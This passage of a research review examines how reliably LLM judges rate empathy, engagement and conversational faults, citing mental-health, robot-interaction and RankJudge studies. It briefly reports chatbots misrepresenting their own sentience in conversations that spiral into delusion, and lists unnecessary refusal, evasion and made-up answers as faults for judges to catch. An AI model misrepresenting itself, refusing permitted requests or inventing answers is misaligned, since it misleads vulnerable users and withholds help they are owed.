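*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) already uses a language model to score people's supportive messages on all six Lend an Ear questions, on the grounds that models can do this reliably. The results above support this for five of the questions, but not for the one about dismissing emotions.

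### Inflated scores in mental-health support

LLM judges' agreement with experts appears to differ when language models write most of the replies. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) collected ten replies, one from a human and nine from language models, to each of 1,000 messages from people seeking help. Three experts with psychiatric training rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes without knowing who had written them. Four LLM judges did the same. The researchers released the ratings as MentalBench-Align.

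The attributes form two scales. The Cognitive Support Score covers guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety. The Affective Resonance Score covers empathy (warmth, validation and concern), helpfulness (reducing distress) and understanding (reflecting the person's emotional state accurately).

To measure agreement, Badawi and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things being scored. They averaged each source's scores over all the conversations and compared the averages for nine sources, leaving out a judge's own replies. There are two versions:

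consistency = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

absolute agreement = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSC − MSE) / n)

Here k is the number of raters and n the number of sources. MSR measures how much the sources differ, MSC how much the raters differ in their average scores, and MSE the remaining variation. Suppose the experts give three chatbots averages of 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, and a judge gives them 3.8, 4.3 and 4.8. The judge scores every chatbot 0.8 higher than the experts do, so MSE is 0 and consistency is a perfect 1. MSR is 0.5 and MSC is 0.96, so absolute agreement is 0.5 / (0.5 + 2 × 0.96 / 3), or 0.44.

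The actual results for empathy look much like this example. The last four columns show how far each judge's average was above or below the experts' average.

| Attribute | Consistency, four judges | Absolute agreement, four judges | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 | +0.77 | +0.49 | +0.44 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.10 | +0.46 | +0.12 | −0.14 |
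| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 | +0.39 | +0.40 | +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 | +0.22 | +0.21 | +0.25 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.64 | +0.82 | +0.70 | +0.58 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 | +0.67 | +0.75 | +0.47 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 | +0.35 | +0.40 | +0.30 |

All four judges ranked the sources for empathy in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them at least half a point too high. Even this agreement on order is uncertain, because it is based on only nine averages. GPT-4o's consistency of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.89.

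Good consistency between averages also doesn't mean that a judge can score a single reply reliably. GPT-4o's mean squared error for empathy was 1.39, of which its average inflation of 0.82 points accounts for 0.67 (0.82²). The remaining 0.72 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.85 points per reply after correcting for the inflation. The same calculation gives 0.88 to 0.90 for the other judges. These errors are nearly as large as the gap between the experts' averages for the most and least empathetic models, which was about one point. Subtracting a constant could therefore make a judge's average for a chatbot accurate while leaving its scores for individual replies unreliable.

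Some of this error probably comes from the experts. They spent 5 to 10 minutes reviewing each conversation and its ten replies, which leaves between four and nine seconds for each of the 70 ratings.

Relevance and safety had the lowest consistency, and Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging them may require expertise that the models lack. The scores point to a simpler explanation, which is that some judges gave nearly every reply 5 out of 5 and so could not rank the sources, whatever their expertise. In seven of the 28 combinations of judge and attribute, the judge's average was above 4.86. Consistency was below 0.54 in all seven and at least 0.68 in the other 21. The seven include Gemini's scores for understanding, an attribute on which the other judges did well. Claude was the least lenient on relevance and safety and had the highest consistency on both. However, a judge might give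 so many 5s because it doesn't notice problems that an expert would.

*aipsy-judge* (2026) found none of three leading models reliable for grading the safety of mental-health conversations, although it compared them with only one psychologist. Soothing language may be part of the reason. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's finding that superficial features, particularly apologetic wording, can flip judges' safety preferences by up to 98%.

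### Psychological grounding

A smaller test found similar inflation with a newer judge. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) studied how a chatbot can refuse a dangerous request while still supporting the person who made it. One of its criteria, psychological grounding, scores from 1 to 5 whether a reply uses a recognizable strategy such as empathetic validation or de-escalation. The judge was Qwen 3.5 397B, chosen from three candidates because it agreed best with people. Two human annotators rated the same 50 replies.

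On average, the judge scored grounding 0.56 points higher than one annotator, a business-informatics student, and 0.94 points higher than the other, a doctoral student in psychology. The two annotators agreed little with each other on grounding (kappa 0.20), but they agreed closely on whether the chatbot had refused (0.85) and whether it had pointed to outside help (0.89).

Barmina and colleagues suggest that the judge and the annotators applied different standards. Most of the requests were short and revealed little about the person. The annotators may have compared each reply with psychological theory in general, while the judge may have assessed whether it was reasonably grounded in the little information the chatbot had. The larger gap for the psychology student fits this idea, but the researchers say they did not test it directly. They also leave open which standard is better, since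 a psychologist would usually have more than one message to work from. Another possible cause is self-preference, because a smaller Qwen 3.5 model wrote the replies.

The judge was better at telling the two versions of the chatbot apart than at ranking replies within each version. Of the 50 replies, half came from a chatbot with a generic prompt and half from one told to use psychological strategies. Across all 50, the judge's grounding scores had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.68 with the two annotators' scores. Within each half, the correlations were between 0.20 and 0.48. These within-half figures are rough because each half has only 25 replies, but they suggest that the overall correlations came largely from the obvious difference between the prompts.

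### Why judges can match experts and still miss unempathetic replies

In the six-language MEDAL test, even the best judge had an F1+ below 0.4 on detecting lack of empathy. Several differences between the two studies could explain why this seems to conflict with the near-expert agreement that Kumar and colleagues found.

One difference is that Kumar and colleagues measured graded ratings, while MEDAL measured the detection of uncommon faults. A judge can be excellent at grading replies but useless at detecting such faults. Suppose experts rate 100 replies for empathy, giving 10 a 2, 30 a 3, 40 a 4 and 20 a 5. A judge gives the same ratings, except that it raises every 2 to a 3. Its weighted kappa with the experts is 0.93, because it agrees with them on 90 replies and is only one point off on the other ten. But if a developer counts ratings of 2 or below as a lack of empathy, the judge has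 missed all ten cases and its F1+ is zero.

The choice of statistic can also mislead. The experts in Kumar and colleagues' study had an average F1 of 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME and only 32.0 on Perceived Empathy, even though their agreement, measured by kappa, was higher on Perceived Empathy. An exact match is harder on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale than on EPITOME's three-point one. Comparing the F1 from one study with the kappa from another is therefore a poor way to tell which judge was better.

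Kumar and colleagues' data come close to a test of whether the type of question matters. On the same 50 Lend an Ear conversations, Gemini had a kappa of 0.86 for encouraging elaboration and 0.17 for dismissing emotions. The gap can't be explained by the writers, the experts or the judge, which were the same for both questions. Dismissing emotions is also the question closest to MEDAL's "lack of empathy". The experts had a kappa of 0.49 on it, so the answer was not purely a matter of taste. If few of the 50 conversations contained dismissive replies, Gemini's kappa could be far off, but this would affect the experts' kappa as well.

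Judges do catch some faults in a supporter's behaviour. Gemini did well on unsolicited advice and on supporters who turned the conversation to themselves. Both are visible in the wording, such as "you should" or a story about the supporter's own boss. A dismissive reply such as "We all wish things were different" contains no harsh word and even sounds sympathetic, so a reader has to consider it as a response to the other person's complaint to see why it is dismissive.

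Broad questions may also lower agreement between LLM judges and people. On the single general empathy question in Empathetic Dialogues, Gemini's kappa was only 0.35, compared with 0.53 between experts. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes an earlier mental-health study in which LLM judges and people barely agreed, and suggests that broad criteria and a ten-point scale may have been why. But in both cases the conversations differed from those used with narrower questions, so neither result isolates the effect of breadth.

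MEDAL's human labels are also noisier than a median of three experts' ratings. That noise can't explain all of the difference in results, because the annotators agreed with each other on lack of empathy considerably more than the judges agreed with them.

The effect of using model-written replies in MEDAL is largely untested. Models are good at sounding supportive. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), human raters gave replies by three models average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, and replies by people with a background in psychology 3.71. If nearly every reply acknowledges the user's feelings in polished language, a judge that looks for such language will pass nearly every reply, including those that misread the situation. Human supporters vary more obviously, and some don't acknowledge the user's feelings at all.

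This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Badawi and colleagues' judges could rank sources that were mostly language models, so judges can identify which systems are more empathetic on average even when models wrote the text. The Perceived Empathy collection includes replies by Microsoft's Bing Chat, which Kumar and colleagues left out. Having the same experts and judges rate those replies would be a fairly easy way to test directly whether agreement falls when a model writes the reply.

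There is better evidence that the size of the difference in empathy matters. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), three to five people rated each of several replies to the same question, and the median ratings determined which reply in a pair was more empathetic. People used the scale very differently but tended to agree on the order. GPT-4o agreed with the human order on 77.9% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 79.7%. The models could recognize large differences, such as between an empathetic reply and a short neutral one, but were less reliable when the replies had similar length and content and differed only subtly in empathy. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task reached 78.0%, so the larger models were not obviously limited by general ability.

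A judge's success at comparing an empathetic chatbot with a blunt one is therefore weak evidence that it can find a usually empathetic chatbot's worst replies. The low correlations within each half of Barmina and colleagues' data support this conclusion.

### Whether the recipient felt understood

Even perfect agreement with experts would not show how the recipient felt. The people who described their troubles for the Perceived Empathy collection also rated the replies they received, using six of the nine questions. Gemini's ratings were most similar to the experts', but the recipients' ratings agreed less with the experts' (median kappa 0.11) than with the crowdworkers' (0.33).

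Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding that crowdworkers understand recipients better. Both groups may have given high ratings out of politeness, and weighted kappa is higher when two raters are similarly generous. The comparison also left out Gemini. Gemini's kappa with the crowdworkers on the same six questions was between 0.06 and 0.13, so its agreement with the recipients may well have been low too, but this is a guess.

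Suh and colleagues directly compared an LLM judge's ratings with those of chatbot users. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company used chatbots for their own work and personal problems. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot's replies on seven qualities, including whether it had understood their feelings, grasped their point of view and shown interest, and they could mark any quality as not applicable. GPT-4o then read 672 of the conversations, along with definitions of the seven qualities, and gave each an overall empathy score.

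The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the users' average ratings. When the researchers rounded both to five levels, they matched in 48.7% of conversations, barely better than the 47% that always answering "Very good" would have achieved. The judge was within one level of the user in 96.0% of conversations, slightly below the 97.0% that always answering "Good" would have achieved. Users had rated only 20 of the 672 conversations as poor or very poor, so the study provides little evidence about whether the judge could recognize a conversation that had upset someone.

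Some transcripts lacked information the judge needed. One user marked the chatbot down for not suggesting videos, but had never asked for any. Another, who wanted to adopt a kind but firm style of leadership, began with the words "simple steps to adopt", and the chatbot assumed they wanted to adopt a child. A judge might make the same assumption and see nothing wrong.

Users' empathy ratings may also reflect their overall satisfaction. Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, analysed the same conversations and found a correlation of 0.64 between perceived empathy and satisfaction. Feeling understood may make people more satisfied, or people who got what they wanted may remember the chatbot as more understanding. Either way, a judge that assessed only the wording would not fully reproduce the ratings. A single poor reply was also associated with a drop of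 about 0.66 points in the overall empathy rating.

The users in this study talked to models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, and the LLM judge is no longer current either. More recent research with recipients of support has mostly compared writers rather than judges. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of people dealing with verbal harassment, participants felt more heard after reading replies by language models (average 5.43) than after reading replies by human experts (4.15) or non-experts (4.39). Running LLM judges on those replies would show whether their preference for model-written support matches the recipients', and whether they can identify the replies that left people feeling unheard.

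## Estimating engagement

Engagement, like feeling understood, is a state of the participant, so a judge with only a transcript has to infer it. *Predictive Engagement* (Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a user's inclination to keep interacting with a dialogue system. Researchers have measured it by asking outside readers how interesting a reply is, by asking participants how involved they felt, and by recording behaviour such as how long people talk. These measures can easily disagree. For example, someone who loves a chatbot's account of deep-sea fish may stop reading because their bus has come, while someone else may send 20 irritated messages because the chatbot keeps misreading an order number.

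### Interesting replies and engaged participants

Ghazarian and colleagues had crowdworkers rate how engaging 297 replies were, showing them only each reply and the message before it. The replies came from 50 conversations that participants had already rated. The average reply rating in each conversation correlated at 0.85 with the participants' rating of the whole conversation. This may largely reflect the difference between people and weak chatbots, because half of the conversations were between two people and half were with early chatbots. Conversation ratings predicted the ratings of individual replies less well (a correlation of 0.60).

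A participant's own sense of engagement has several parts. *Development and Validation of Engagement and Rapport Scales for Evaluating User Experience* (Kurata, Saeki and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire for Japanese students practising English with a human or AI tutor. It asks about effort (trying to talk as much as possible), concentration, enjoyment, and warmth towards the tutor. A transcript contains some evidence of effort but very little of concentration.

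Self-reports can be unreliable too. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly answers to related questions correlate, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It was between 0.86 and 0.93 for the questions about warmth, but as low as 0.24 for the three about concentration when the partner was human. A judge can't reasonably be expected to predict answers that are so inconsistent with each other.

### What conversation length shows

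Conversation length is easy to record, and it was an official sign of engagement in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for users of Amazon's voice assistant. After each conversation, Amazon asked users to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with that chatbot again. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, reported that median duration correlated at 0.81 with these ratings. They acknowledged that misunderstandings could also lengthen conversations, because users would have to repeat and correct themselves, but they judged this effect negligible after looking at a random sample. Ghazarian and colleagues still objected that a long conversation might only mean that the two sides had trouble understanding each other.

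Both could be right, because the 0.81 appears to have been calculated across chatbots, not individual conversations. A better chatbot can have longer conversations on average even if many of the long ones are frustrating. When Venkatesh and colleagues tried to predict the ratings of individual conversations from their duration, number of turns and wording, their best model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the actual ratings.

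A chatbot can also earn good ratings even if most of its conversations are short. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes Chirpy Cardinal, a chatbot that reached the Alexa Prize finals with an average rating of 3.6, within 0.1 of the highest-ranked chatbots. Half of its conversations ended within 2 minutes 16 seconds, while one in ten lasted more than 12 minutes.

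Repeat use is also an ambiguous sign of engagement. Alexa users who had talked to the same chatbot at least twice gave it an average rating of 2.8, slightly below the average of 3 for all users.

More recent studies suggest that whether longer conversations are better depends on their purpose. Züfle and colleagues found that, when strangers had been told to chat for at least 25 minutes, picking the longer transcript distinguished a very successful conversation from a very unsuccessful one 83.2% of the time. The same team collected 200 phone calls in which people booked or changed a flight. For these, picking the shorter call matched human verdicts on how well the agent had done the task 65.0% of the time, and no LLM judge did better.

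Gooding and Grefenstette's *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025), a Google DeepMind study of about 2,100 conversations with an AI assistant, also found lower satisfaction in longer conversations. Each additional turn was associated with a drop of about 0.08 points on a five-point scale. Satisfaction was also lower when the assistant's replies resembled one another, as they do when it keeps apologizing for the same failure. Ghazarian and colleagues had warned about this pattern.

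A conversation can also be long because the user is absorbed in something harmful, so a developer who treated length as success would rate such conversations highly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations.

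### Twenty-five conversations with a robot

*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with what participants said they felt. The conversations came from an earlier study, *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (Irfan, Miniota and colleagues, 2024). Its participants were 25 older adults, with an average age of about 75. Each talked in Swedish for about seven minutes with a robot running GPT-3.5, then rated the experience on a questionnaire.

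Lockwood and colleagues translated the transcripts into English with Google Translate and gave them to five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered the questionnaire as if it were the robot, rating statements such as "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me" from 1 to 5. Each model completed the questionnaire five times per conversation, for a total of 625 ratings.

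| Quality | Participants' average | Models' averages | Participants' standard deviation | Models' standard deviations | Correlation with participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 4.00 | 3.32 to 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.61 to 0.89 | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| Satisfaction | 3.29 | 3.56 to 4.06 | 1.12 | 0.40 to 0.77 | 0.18 to 0.65 |
| Interest | 3.20 | 3.38 to 4.36 | 1.12 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.34 to 0.67 |
| Comfort | 3.00 | 3.60 to 4.14 | 1.26 | 0.44 to 0.85 | −0.67 to −0.44 |

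The models' ratings were too high for everything except enjoyment and varied less than the participants' ratings. Repeated ratings were very consistent, though this isn't evidence that they were accurate. Intraclass correlations were 0.82 for GPT-3.5, 0.94 to 0.95 for the other OpenAI models and at least 0.99 for the Claude models.

The 625 ratings cover only 25 conversations. The highest correlation for enjoyment, 0.72, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.87, and the lowest, 0.46, has an interval of about 0.08 to 0.72. The study therefore gives fairly clear evidence that the best models could detect enjoyment, but little evidence about which model is best.

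The models did surprisingly well compared with human experts. Irfan and colleagues had three researchers watch videos of the same conversations and rate how much each participant enjoyed them. The researchers' ratings had rank correlations of 0.26 with how much fun participants reported and 0.39 with satisfaction, neither statistically significant. The models had only a machine-translated transcript. Their advantage could be partly luck because there were so few conversations, but there is no sign that the lack of video made their ratings worse.

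The language models may not have needed much understanding of the conversation. Lockwood and colleagues also tried VADER, a simple program that scores text by looking up positive and negative words. Its scores correlated at 0.67 with enjoyment and 0.56 with satisfaction, about as well as the language models' ratings. Its correlation with interest was 0.33, lower than most of the models' but nearly the same as the weakest one's.

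### The comfort result

Lockwood and colleagues present the negative correlations for comfort as their central finding. Participants had rated the statement "It felt strange talking to the robot", and the researchers reversed these ratings to measure comfort. The people the models rated as most comfortable tended to score lowest on this measure. The researchers attribute this to the models mistaking engagement for comfort and having no access to strangeness that participants felt but didn't express.

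A mistake in coding the participants' answers seems more likely. If the models had only failed to detect strangeness that participants felt but didn't mention, the correlation should have been near zero. If they had rated enjoyment as comfort, it should have been positive, because participants who enjoyed talking to the robot generally found it less strange.

Irfan and colleagues' analysis supports this last point. They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84 for satisfaction, fun, interest and reversed strangeness. For k questions with similar spreads and an average correlation of r,

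alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

An alpha of 0.84 for four questions therefore means an average correlation of about 0.57 between them. They also report that leaving out any one question lowered alpha, so reversed strangeness must have had an average correlation of at least about 0.5 with the other three. The experts' enjoyment ratings also had a correlation of 0.42 with reversed strangeness.

VADER's results also suggest that the participants' comfort scores may have been coded backwards. VADER measures only how positive the words are. Its scores rose with enjoyment, satisfaction and interest, so they should also have risen with comfort. Instead, Lockwood and colleagues found a correlation of −0.27, which was not statistically significant. Reversing the comfort scores would change this to 0.27 and the models' correlations to between 0.44 and 0.67, almost the same as for enjoyment.

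Such a mistake would not have shown up in the averages, because the participants' average was 3.00, exactly the middle of the scale, and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged. The finding that the models' comfort ratings were about 0.9 points too high therefore holds whether or not the scores were reversed.

The mistake would have been easy to make because the public record of the data, *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES) Dataset* (2024), lists the strangeness statement in its original wording. If the scores in the file had already been reversed, reversing them again would have made high scores indicate strangeness instead of comfort. Anyone with the file can check by correlating the strangeness scores with the fun scores. A clearly positive correlation would mean that the strangeness scores were already reversed.

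Lockwood and colleagues also report that seven of 25 participants combined high enjoyment with high strangeness, and that the models rated all seven as comfortable. That many would be surprising, because enjoyment was strongly associated with low strangeness in the original analysis. If the coding was wrong, these seven enjoyed the conversation and did not find it strange, and the models rated them correctly.

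Lockwood and colleagues support their explanation mainly with a control experiment on 96 synthetic conversations whose mood was happy, neutral, frustrated or hostile. As the mood improved, the models' ratings rose on four of the five items (ρ = 1.0) and fell on strangeness (ρ = −1.0). The researchers count this as a replication of the failure. But a hostile conversation with a robot should seem stranger than a happy one, so if the models were rating strangeness, they gave the expected answer. The result would be a failure only if the scores had already been reversed to represent comfort, and the paper describes them as strangeness scores. Either way, the experiment can't show that the models disagree with people, because no participants rated these conversations.

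The machine translation is a weaker explanation. It may have removed Swedish wording that hinted at discomfort, but losing information would normally move the correlation towards zero, not make it strongly negative.

A small live study provides some separate evidence that models underestimate strangeness. Four members of the researchers' laboratory talked to a small humanoid robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both the participant and the model rated each conversation. On average, participants rated strangeness 3.50 and the model rated it 1.25. Nearly all of this gap comes from two people who discussed souls and consciousness with the robot and rated the strangeness 5, while the model rated it 1. This fits the idea that people can enjoy a conversation and find it very odd without saying so, but two people are too few to show how often that happens.

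### Predicting satisfaction from transcripts

Larger studies have found much weaker agreement than the robot study did. Züfle and colleagues compared model judgments with participants' ratings across 1,636 conversations between strangers. The highest rank correlations were 0.28 for a judge reading transcripts (Qwen3.5-27B) and 0.32 for a different judge listening to audio (Phi-4-Multimodal). One reason may be that 1,510 of the conversations fell into the middle category of success, where they differed little.

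Engagement is also hard to estimate because people want different things and use rating scales differently. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from 90 users for 6,474 replies in Chinese conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill. When judges were given no information about the user, their scores had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21 with these ratings. The researchers then gave the judge a summary of how the same user had rated replies on other kinds of task, including what separated a 3 from a 4 for that person, and adjusted its scores to match the user's usual range. The correlation rose to 0.36.

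Much of this gain probably came from information about how generously each person rates. A method that reused the user's ratings of similar earlier replies reached 0.33. The judge with a summary was better at finding replies that left users dissatisfied, but its F1 was still only 0.37. Reusing old ratings scored 0.24 on this task, and the judges without personal information scored at most 0.30. These tests used Qwen3-8B, a small model, as the judge. Replacing it with GPT-5.4-mini raised weighted kappa from 0.34 to 0.42 on a subset of 20 users.

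Some people rate more generously than others, and comparing conversations by the same person avoids this problem. Gooding and Grefenstette did this for 76 users, and a language model reading the transcripts picked the user's preferred conversation 70.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across users, so for some of them it was probably no better than guessing.

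A second method in the same study was almost as accurate, at 68.2%, without interpreting the content. It was trained on other users' ratings to predict satisfaction from the timing of turns and how far the meaning shifted from one turn to the next. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 80.2%, so a language model judging the transcript evidently misses useful information. The language model did better on accessibility support (75.1% against 70.6%), where users tend to say whether they are satisfied, but worse on brainstorming (67.5% against 74.4%).

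LLM judges and users also disagreed about job interviews conducted by an AI system. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text x LLM x Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (2025) found consistently weak correlations between the judges' scores and candidates' satisfaction. The result is harder to interpret because only some candidates gave a rating, and those with strong feelings may have been more likely to do so.

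### Signs in text, voice and later behaviour

Judges can be very good at recognizing signs of engagement visible in the text. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini and human annotators agreed on 89.9% of labels for whether a user's message expressed curiosity (kappa 0.84). Borah and colleagues describe expressed curiosity as observable behaviour, not a measure of what the user felt.

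Signs of engagement in the text can also conflict. In one of the study's collections, users' replies were about six words longer after a chatbot asked a question that invited exploration or reflection than after a more routine question, but users were slightly less likely to ask a question themselves. The extra words may not mean greater interest, since "What assumptions are you making?" needs a longer answer than "What format should I use?"

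The experts who watched the robot conversations judged engagement partly from signs that would appear in a transcript, such as asking the robot questions, sharing personal experiences, or saying "Let's talk about something else". They also used signs that usually would not appear in one, such as sighing, a flat voice and restless movement. Even with video, the experts sometimes read the same sign in opposite ways. When one participant laughed, one expert saw great enjoyment and rated the exchange 5, while the others saw frustration and rated it 2 and 3.

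Current models also don't reliably benefit from hearing the voice. In Züfle and colleagues' tests, Phi-4-Multimodal did better with audio than with transcripts (0.32 against 0.21), but Qwen2.5-Omni did much worse (0.09 against 0.24). Lockwood and colleagues tried adding emotion labels and pictures of faces, which did not help with comfort. But a model had inferred the labels from the transcripts, and the faces were artificial images matched to those labels, so neither added information about the participants. The experiment therefore didn't test whether real video would help.

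Researchers have to ask participants about some experiences because they leave no evidence that a judge could use. The answers should still be treated with some caution. One person in the robot study tried to change the subject twice, fidgeted and turned to the experimenters for help, but then rated the conversation highly. Irfan and colleagues suggest that this person may have wanted to please the researchers or enjoyed the novelty of talking to a robot.

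None of these studies compared a judge's scores with return visits or dropout, which would be a useful check on both judges and questionnaires. The nearest evidence comes from the live robot study, where one participant said after several turns of a guessing game that they didn't want to talk any more. The model lowered its enjoyment rating from 4 to 2 only after the participant said this. To test whether a judge can predict dropout, researchers would have to cut transcripts off several turns before the end and ask the judge which users were about to leave. They would also need to know why people left, because some would have got what they came for.

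## What stronger models, reasoning and better prompts change

Much of the evidence against LLM judges comes from models that their developers have since replaced, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Newer models may not have the same problems, especially as many now reason at length before answering. RankJudge (Tang et al., May 2026) compares 21 more recent judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

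### How RankJudge works

Each test item is based on a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report. GPT-5.5 writes two separate conversations about the document between a user and an assistant. In one, a single reply contains a single fault, while in the other the assistant faces a similar difficulty but handles it well. For example, if the fault is a made-up answer, the user in both conversations asks something the document doesn't cover, and in the better one the assistant admits that it doesn't know. A judge therefore can't identify the worse conversation just by looking for such a question.

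GPT-5.5 then checks that the plan for the conversations makes sense, that the fault appears only in the intended reply, and that the document supports every other factual claim. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed these checks, and 652 remained after further filtering.

The judge sees both conversations and a prompt that defines seven types of fault and specifies that the worse conversation has exactly one faulty reply. To succeed, the judge must correctly identify the better conversation, the faulty turn and the type of fault. With three turns per conversation, as in the paper's main example, a random guess would get all three right 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/7 of the time, or about 2%.

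In that example, the user asks whether some variables in an image-generation method are learned. The assistant replies that it can't tell from the material whether the training procedure adjusts them, although the source paper states that it doesn't. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b identified the right conversation and turn, but it received no credit because it labeled the fault as evasion instead of an unnecessary refusal.

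Tang and colleagues rate the judges with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. Each match here is between a judge and a pair of conversations, and the judge wins if it earns full credit. If J is the judge's strength and D is the pair's difficulty,

P(full credit) = J / (J + D)

The researchers convert strengths and difficulties to the Elo scale used in chess:

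rating = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(strength or difficulty)

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1959, which corresponds to a strength of about 14.0. A pair rated 1525 has a difficulty of about 1.15, so the model's chance of full credit on that pair is 14.0 / (14.0 + 1.15), or 92%. The chance is 48% for Claude Opus 4.7, rated 1510, and about 1% for gpt-oss-20b, which had the lowest rating, 762.

The best and worst judges are therefore nearly 1,200 points apart. On any given pair, this multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by almost 1,000. The choice of model matters a great deal, but neither size nor price is a reliable guide. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, was rated 1695, well above Opus 4.7, and cost less than a tenth as much per item as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

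### Which faults the judges missed

The type of fault had a large effect on difficulty:

| Fault | Pairs in final set | Median difficulty rating | Pairs removed as among the hardest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed clarification | 103 | 1525 | 23 of 126 |
| Disorganized answer | 30 | 1475 | 3 of 33 |
| Self-contradiction | 88 | between 849 and 1475 | 4 of 92 |
| Evasion | 108 | between 849 and 1475 | 3 of 111 |
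| Forgotten instruction | 79 | between 849 and 1475 | 1 of 80 |
| Made-up answer | 104 | 849 | 0 of 104 |
| Unnecessary refusal | 140 | 849 | 0 of 140 |

A missed clarification is when an assistant answers an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant. These cases may be hard to judge partly because some labels are debatable. When the researchers checked 120 pairs by hand, they found a wrong or ambiguous label in 17, of which 11 were missed clarifications. They could see the judges' answers while checking, so the audit was not fully independent. Label errors probably have little effect on the ranking, though, because it barely changed when the researchers put the hardest 5% of pairs back.

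Disorganized answers are hard to judge because they contain the same correct facts as good ones. They bury the main point among minor details, so the judge has to notice the order in which the assistant presents the facts.

The self-contradictions are deliberately subtle. For example, the assistant might call something the primary factor and later, in different words, describe it as one of several. The median difficulty of these pairs lies somewhere between the values for the easiest and hardest faults, so the formula gives only a rough range for each judge's chance of full credit on a typical self-contradiction. That chance is at least 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55% to 98% for Opus 4.7, and 2% to 38% for gpt-oss-20b. The four strongest judges also rarely confused self-contradictions with other faults, while the four weakest labelled a large share of them as evasion.

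This is a far better result than GPT-3.5's on the ABC-Eval conversations, but the task is easier in two ways. The judge is told that there is exactly one fault, so the test can't measure how often the judge would report a contradiction in a faultless conversation. Most of GPT-3.5's self-contradiction flags were false alarms of this kind. The judge can also use the source document. The assistant's first claim is always correct, so a judge could often find the contradiction by checking the later claim against the document, without comparing the two turns. Open-ended conversations usually have no such document.

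Weaker judges used "evasion" as a default answer. Evasion was the fault in about 17% of pairs, but the judge that overused it most chose it in roughly 58%, an excess of 41.6 percentage points. The weakest judges underused missed clarification by about 15 points and unnecessary refusal by about 18. Gemini 3.1 Pro was within 2 points of the true share for every fault.

In some of these errors, the judge may have found the fault but given it the wrong label, because the definitions of evasion and unnecessary refusal both mention hedging. But weak judges were also worse at finding the fault. The judges' ranking stayed almost the same (a Spearman correlation of 0.968) when the researchers ignored the type of fault and required only the right conversation and turn.

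A default answer can also be right by luck. In one pair of conversations about Monsanto's annual report, the fault happened to be evasion. gpt-oss-20b, which ranked last, got full credit, while GPT-5.5, which ranked second, chose the wrong conversation.

### Revised prompts and longer reasoning

Opus 4.7 came only 11th, below the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tang and colleagues looked through its mistakes and wrote four new prompts to prevent them:

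- The first added hints about faults that the model confused. One hint was that a contradiction about a side issue is still a contradiction and shouldn't count as evasion.
- The second required the model to weigh two or three possible faults against each other before choosing.
- The third combined such a comparison with explicit rules for telling the faults apart.
- The fourth began with five diagnostic questions, such as whether the reply conflicts with anything the assistant said earlier.

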